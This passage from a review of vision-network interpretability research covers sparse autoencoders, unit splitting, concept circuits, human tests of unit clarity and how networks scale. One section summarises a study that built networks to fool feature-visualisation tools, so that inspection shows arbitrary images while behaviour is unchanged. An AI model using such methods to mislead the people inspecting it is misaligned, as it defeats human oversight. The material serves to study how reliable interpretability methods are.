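The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active features small. In the example with cars, cats and lamps, the method could learn three features from the two mixed units, one for each object.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1, where Cammarata and colleagues had found curve units with gaps in the range of orientations. The autoencoders produced additional curve features that fill such gaps and that nobody had seen when looking at units. Naming units one by one had therefore missed some of the detectors, even in the best-studied family of clear units. The known curve units are an incomplete account of how the network represents curves,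 though the evidence that they detect curves is unaffected.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work with k-sparse autoencoders, which fix the number of active features. It reports examples of superposition across layers, where a feature is spread over units in more than one layer. According to the paper, understanding the whole network still requires more work, including automated ways to interpret the features.

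A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activations perfectly, so anyone interpreting its features is interpreting an approximation of the layer. Retraining it from a different random initialization can also produce different features, which makes it harder to regard any one set as the network's own concepts.

### Splitting units without changing the network

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the approximation by splitting a unit's incoming weights instead of training a new network. Like *PURE*, their method groups the strongest activations by the contributions that caused them, but it chooses the number of groups from the data. It then creates one subunit for each group. If an earlier unit clearly matters more for one group, that group's subunit receives the whole weight from the earlier unit. Otherwise the subunits share it.

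Suppose the unit for dogs and mazes has weights of 2 for fur, 3 for parallel lines and 1 for brightness. *DUNE* could split them as follows:

| | Fur | Lines | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maze subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

For a picture with activations of 4, 0 and 2, the original unit computes 8 + 0 + 2 = 10. The dog subunit computes 9 and the maze subunit 1, which also add up to 10. Since the subunits' weights add up to the original unit's, the network's output stays exactly the same.

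Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on vision networks, mainly DINOv2, which is a vision transformer. It divides an image into patches and relates them to each other instead of sliding filters across the image. They compared the method with several kinds of sparse autoencoder, and all the methods produced up to eight times as many features as there were units. In one test, they chose the best single concept for each feature and measured how well it predicted the feature's activation on new images. The table gives the average correlation, the share of the variation in the original activations that each method preserved, and the network's accuracy when it used the rebuilt activations.

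| | Correlation with one concept | Variation preserved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.10 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.11 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0.08 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 0.32 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.33 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| *DUNE* | 0.34 | 100% | 84.3% |

The autoencoders with clearer features lost some accuracy, and the one that kept its accuracy had features no clearer than the original units. *DUNE* had clearer features without losing accuracy, although its lead in correlation over the Archetypal autoencoder is about the size of the variation between its own runs.

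The size of the correlations matters more here than the ranking. A correlation of 0.34 means that one concept explains only about 12% of the variation in a feature's activation, even for the best features. For the original units, it explains about 1%. The correlations may be low partly because another model estimated which concepts were present, and its list may not have included the right ones. The original units are also from a transformer, so we can't infer from their low figure how a convolutional layer would score.

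The method can be applied to convolutional networks, but only to filters that take input from one position at a time, not to the larger filters that InceptionV1 uses to combine pieces of curves. A 2025 method by Hesse and colleagues splits convolutional channels exactly, but according to Bağcı and colleagues, it needs labelled examples and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret.

Like *PURE*, *DUNE* splits each unit separately, so several units may each produce a dog subunit. It can therefore make units more exclusive and still leave a concept spread over several of them.

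### Following a concept through several layers

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) looks for combinations of units that extend across layers. It starts with one image and finds the units whose activation for that image ranks in the top 1% across a dataset. From each of these units, it searches for connected units in the next layer, and repeats the search until it finds no more. Two units are connected if setting the earlier one to zero considerably weakens the later one and their top images overlap more than average. For example, the overlap is 0.3 if 30 of the earlier unit's 100 top images are also top images for the later one.

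Using a picture of a scoreboard, Kwon and colleagues found 17 such circuits in ResNet-50, including one for sky, one for flags and one for clocks. To test whether the circuits matter, they removed all the units in them and recorded the network's average score for the class before it converted its scores into probabilities. They used 100 ImageNet pictures and removed the same number of units in each condition.

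| Units removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Random units | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Units in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Units outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly include units that matter for the picture. But the search starts from units that are unusually active for that picture, whereas many of the random units were probably almost inactive. Removing an inactive unit changes little, whatever concept it represents. A fairer comparison would be to remove equally active units that belong to no circuit.

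In a better example, ResNet-50 classified a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a football. One circuit in the last block of layers had top images typical of footballs. Setting its units to zero raised the score for the correct breed, as did strengthening a circuit for features of the dog. Both effects were in the direction expected from the labels, as with the tree units in the image generator.

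The circuits still consist of single units, and their labels come from top images, so a mixed unit can cause the same confusion as before. Requiring connected units to share top images reduces this risk but may also exclude real connections to mixed units. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strong connections remain hard to interpret and that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

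## Human tests of unit interpretability and the effect of scale

Someone who finds a common theme in a unit's top images may be wrong about what the unit responds to. One way to check is to have people use those images to predict the unit's response to new images, which they can do without naming a concept. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to do this for units in the middle of an image network.

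### Choosing between two photographs

The participant sees nine images on one side of the screen that activate a unit very strongly, and nine on the other side that activate it very weakly or drive it far below zero. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, appear in the middle. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit more, says how confident they are, and then learns the right answer. The unit's response to an image is the average of its activation map.

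Random guessing gives 50%. If people either know the answer or guess, and know it in a share k of the trials, their score is

$$s=k+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)$$

so k = 2s − 1. A score of 80% would then mean that people knew the answer 60% of the time.

A high score shows that the example images contain information about the unit that people can use, but not that the unit corresponds to one concept. Participants can match a colour or a texture without having a word for it. They can also succeed with a polysemantic unit. If the examples for the unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars include both, a new photograph of either will match them. Some participants relied on the weakly activating images, so they may have chosen correctly by ruling out the other photograph. Borowski and colleagues admit that participants' correct answers often surprised them, and that they don't know how participants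 reached those answers.

### Photographs against synthesised images

Borowski and colleagues tested units throughout InceptionV1 to find out how useful synthesised images are, and included photographs only as a simple baseline. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Example images shown | Photographs | Synthesised images |
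|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92 | 82 |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91 | 72 |
| One strong, second experiment | 73 | 65 |

Without example images, participants scored close to 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as how much it increases correct predictions compared with no explanation. By that measure, photographs raised accuracy by about 42 percentage points in the first experiment, and synthesised images by about 32. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

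Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this test, because the two images in the middle are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reply if the aim is to predict responses, but people can do that without knowing what causes them. A participant who mistakes a grass unit for a dog unit, because its top photographs all show dogs on grass, will still choose correctly. Synthesised images could expose this mistake, but that wouldn't improve the participant's score.

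Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Scores were slightly higher for units chosen because they looked interpretable than for randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant. This is some evidence that published examples aren't wildly unrepresentative. However, Borowski and colleagues made the test easy on purpose, to find out how well people could do at best, and an easy test may not separate a clear unit from a moderately clear one.

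### Synthesised images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that synthesised images can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They started with a unit F in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of synthesis. This is an easy distinction, because the image doesn't look like a photograph at any stage. A new unit A combines the three:

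$$A=\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max(0,\;F-k(1-E))$$

where k is a large constant. Take k = 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8 and D = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is 8, so A responds as F does. For a photograph of a doughnut with D = 9 and F = 0, both terms are 0. But during synthesis E is 0, so the F term vanishes and A equals D. The search for an image that excites A therefore produces a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs.

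Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer and could make the units' synthesised images show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a method that needs no classifier, because synthesised images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. They added units that stay inactive at ordinary activations and dominate at extreme ones. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same synthesised image, and accuracy didn't change.

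These networks were built to deceive, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that such sabotage may rarely be plausible, so their test of ordinary networks matters more here. If a synthesised image of a cat shows what a cat unit responds to in photographs, the network should process it using much the same units as it uses for a photograph of a cat. The researchers measured how similar the activations were for synthesised images and photographs of the same class. They compared this with the similarity between two photographs of the same class and between photographs of different classes. They found that networks process synthesised images along largely different paths from natural ones. They also proved that synthesis is guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network.

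This makes a synthesised image weaker evidence than it looks. The image shows something that excites the unit, but perhaps not what excites it in photographs. The interpretation of the curve detectors is fairly safe because Cammarata and colleagues also used photographs, drawings and the weights. An interpretation based only on a synthesised image is much less secure.

### Nine networks compared

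Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-choice test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* to find out whether newer and larger networks have units that are easier to interpret. There was reason to expect this, because a larger network can give more features their own units, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

The researchers randomly chose 84 units from each of nine networks, seven of them convolutional and two of them vision transformers (ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B). Across all their experiments they tested 767 units, and thirty people judged each one. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

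| What differs | Networks compared | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size | GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | no improvement, and ConvNeXt-B did worse than GoogLeNet |
| Depth and width | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 | little or none |
| Type of layer | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B | both did worse than GoogLeNet |
| Training images | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each trained on 1 million images or on 400 million with captions | little or none |
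| Training to resist adversarial attacks | ResNet-50, robust ResNet-50 | higher with synthesised images, little or no difference with photographs |

Every network scored about 80% when the examples were photographs. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones didn't have clearer units. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for every network tested with both. With synthesised images, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. That decline is harder to interpret because researchers had developed the synthesis method mainly on the older GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each unit, but other choices may still favour GoogLeNet.

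The researchers tested enough units to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, which they considered the smallest difference that matters in practice. They could have missed smaller differences, but their finding of no improvement is still strong evidence that scale alone does not make units much clearer.

Scores also varied widely between units in the same network, which the averages don't show. In most networks, a unit's depth was only weakly related to its score. But in the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, later layers scored clearly higher than early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on huge datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder.

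#### Harder choices

The researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme photographs in the middle. They replaced the very strongest images with images at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and used correspondingly weak ones. The examples at the sides stayed the same.

Scores dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further after that. With synthesised images, people were already close to guessing at the 99th percentile. This change in difficulty is larger than it sounds, though Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as small. In the easy version, the examples came from a unit's 180 strongest images and the test images were the next 20, whereas the 99th percentile of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs is around rank 13,000. An image at that rank still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do. Someone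 who understood what the unit detects should do well with it, so the drop suggests that people learn little about a unit from its top images beyond what its other top images look like.

The test would be unfair if a unit's moderate activations came from a different kind of image than its strongest ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the distribution of activations for 15 random GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak in each. They take this as a sign that a unit behaves the same way across its whole range of activations. But a single peak doesn't rule out a second subject. In the earlier example of a unit whose activations run from 60 to 100 for cats and from 50 to 90 for cars, the two ranges merge into one peak. If some units do have a different subject at moderate activations, their top images are a poor guide to what they respond to and a poor basis for naming them.

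#### The assumption that features lie along units

The approach assumes that features correspond to single units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the assumption can't be entirely misguided, because people do better than chance. They add that this result doesn't rule out other ways of storing features, and they did not test the question in a separate experiment.

Above-chance scores only weakly support the assumption. Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions can look coherent too, so people might also do well with those. A better check would be to run the same test on random directions and on directions trained for a concept, then see whether units score higher.

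### Scoring units without people

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues released their data so that others could develop a cheaper substitute. They tried two simple predictors, how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image and how rarely the unit is active, but neither had a meaningful relationship with the human scores.

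*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents an automated score that correlates well with the human results. The workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that a further experiment with people supported the score's predictions. The Brendel Group's page of interactive charts shows that the score also reproduces the ranking of the nine networks. Automating the score makes it possible to evaluate every unit in a network, or to train networks for higher scores. But as in the human test, a unit that responds to two different subjects can still score well.

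*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* measures clarity and polysemanticity separately. Clarity is how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's examples, and polysemanticity is whether those examples contain several distinct subjects. The paper includes user studies that compare these measures with people's perceptions.

### Neurons that recur in different networks

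If a unit corresponds to something real in the data, a separately trained network might develop a similar one. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, call these recurring units Rosetta Neurons and study how their number changes as networks grow. The vision networks they study are all transformers, with about 80 million to 5 billion weights. A "neuron" here is a unit that outputs one number for each image patch.

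The researchers paired a network that analyses images with one that generates them, at about the same size. They took 50,000 generated images and recorded every neuron's activation at every position in both networks, resizing the activation maps where the grids differed. They then calculated the correlation between each neuron u in one network and each neuron v in the other:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{u_t-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

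where t runs over all T positions in all the images, μ is a neuron's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. Two neurons count as a match only if each is the other's best partner. Suppose these are the correlations between two neurons in each network:

| | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| u₂ | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Neurons u₁ and v₁ match because each is the other's best partner. The best partner for u₂ is also v₁, but v₁'s best partner is u₁, so u₂ has no match.

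The rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak or accidental. Dravid and colleagues therefore applied it to untrained networks and found hardly any matches. They also shuffled the positions in one network's activations, so that the correlations were between unrelated places, and only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The number did not grow systematically with size in either case. The matches in trained networks evidently reflect similar responses to the same images.

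#### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

The number of shared neurons R grew with the number of neurons N approximately as

$$R=c\,N^{\alpha}$$

with an exponent α between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on which networks the researchers matched. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give 10^0.6, or about four times, as many shared ones. If a network with 50,000 neurons had 2,000 shared neurons, one with 500,000 would have about 8,000. The share would fall from 4% to 1.6%.

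The formula fits the data very closely, but each curve for vision networks has only three to five points, and many smooth curves would fit so few points well. The conclusion that the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the total is safer than the exact formula. The same pattern held for language models with up to 30 billion weights. However, the number of shared neurons showed no steady trend in DINOv3, a vision network whose training puts extra constraints on its intermediate layers, so the pattern depends on how the network learns as well as on its size.

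To see whether shared neurons have a clearer subject, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for hundreds of neurons and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. In larger networks, the proportion judged to have a single subject was higher among shared neurons and lower among the rest. The researchers checked the judge with a task similar to the human test, in which GPT-5.4 saw a neuron's top images and then picked which five of ten new images activated it. It classified 79% of the new images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 had therefore learned something about what activates the neurons, but, like a person, it could succeed even when a neuron had two subjects.

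Dravid and colleagues used one shared neuron in a language model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six programming languages. They took the functions with the highest activation until they had as much text as the collection's JavaScript. About 98% of the selected text was JavaScript. Selecting with a neuron without a match, which had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, gave about 9%, hardly better than the 6% from a random selection. Few units in this report come as close to being a true detector as the shared neuron, but the researchers picked it as a promising example, and telling six programming languages apart is much easier than finding lamps in photographs.

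#### A possible reason

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that features compete for a limited number of neurons, with the less important ones left in superposition. They rank features by importance and assume that importance falls as r^−β, where r is the rank and β is greater than 1. The isolation s of a feature measures how much of its best neuron's activity comes from that feature relative to everything else. The network is assumed to maximise

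$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

The logarithm means that isolating a feature a little helps a lot at first, and then less and less. The constraint means that the total amount of isolation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, with κ a constant. At the best allocation, a little more isolation would be equally valuable for every feature that has any, which gives

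$$s_r=\max\left(0,\;\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\right)$$

Features ranked below the cut-off r₀ get no isolation. In large networks, the cut-off grows approximately as N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67. If the cut-off is at rank 100, ten times as many neurons move it to about 398:

| Rank of the feature | Isolation before | Isolation after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 463 |
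| 50 | 2.2 | 31 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

More features become clean enough to recur in other networks, and those that were already clean become cleaner. The number of neurons grows tenfold while the cut-off grows only fourfold, so most of the added neurons hold mixtures of features. The exponent does not test this account, because β can be set to whatever value fits the data. The growing gap in clarity between shared neurons and the rest is better evidence, because it follows from the account for any β above 1.

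### Why average clarity can stay flat

Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that scale doesn't make units easier to interpret is compatible with Dravid and colleagues' finding that some neurons become clearer, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units in general, while Dravid and colleagues followed a selected minority. Suppose that in the smaller network, 80% of the 2,000 shared neurons and 40% of the other 48,000 have a single subject, which is 41.6% overall. In the larger network, suppose the figures are 95% of 8,000 and 39% of 492,000. The overall figure falls to 39.9%, even though the shared neurons have become much clearer. A random sample of 84 neurons from the larger network would include only one or two shared ones.

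The studies are also hard to compare directly. Zimmermann and colleagues' largest network has 89 million weights, about as many as the smallest in Dravid and colleagues' vision experiments, so the two studies cover almost entirely different sizes. Zimmermann and colleagues relied on people's predictions, while Dravid and colleagues used a model to judge whether the images share a subject. Running the two-choice test on shared and unshared neurons from the same networks would show whether the explanation is right.

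The 2026 result applies to convolutional networks only by analogy. Like a filter, a transformer neuron applies the same weights at every position and produces a map of activations. But attention has already mixed information from across the whole image into the neuron's input at each position, while a filter's input comes only from its own patch. Zimmermann and colleagues tested convolutional networks and found no sign that larger ones have clearer units on average. It is not known whether these networks also contain a small group of shared filters that becomes clearer with size.
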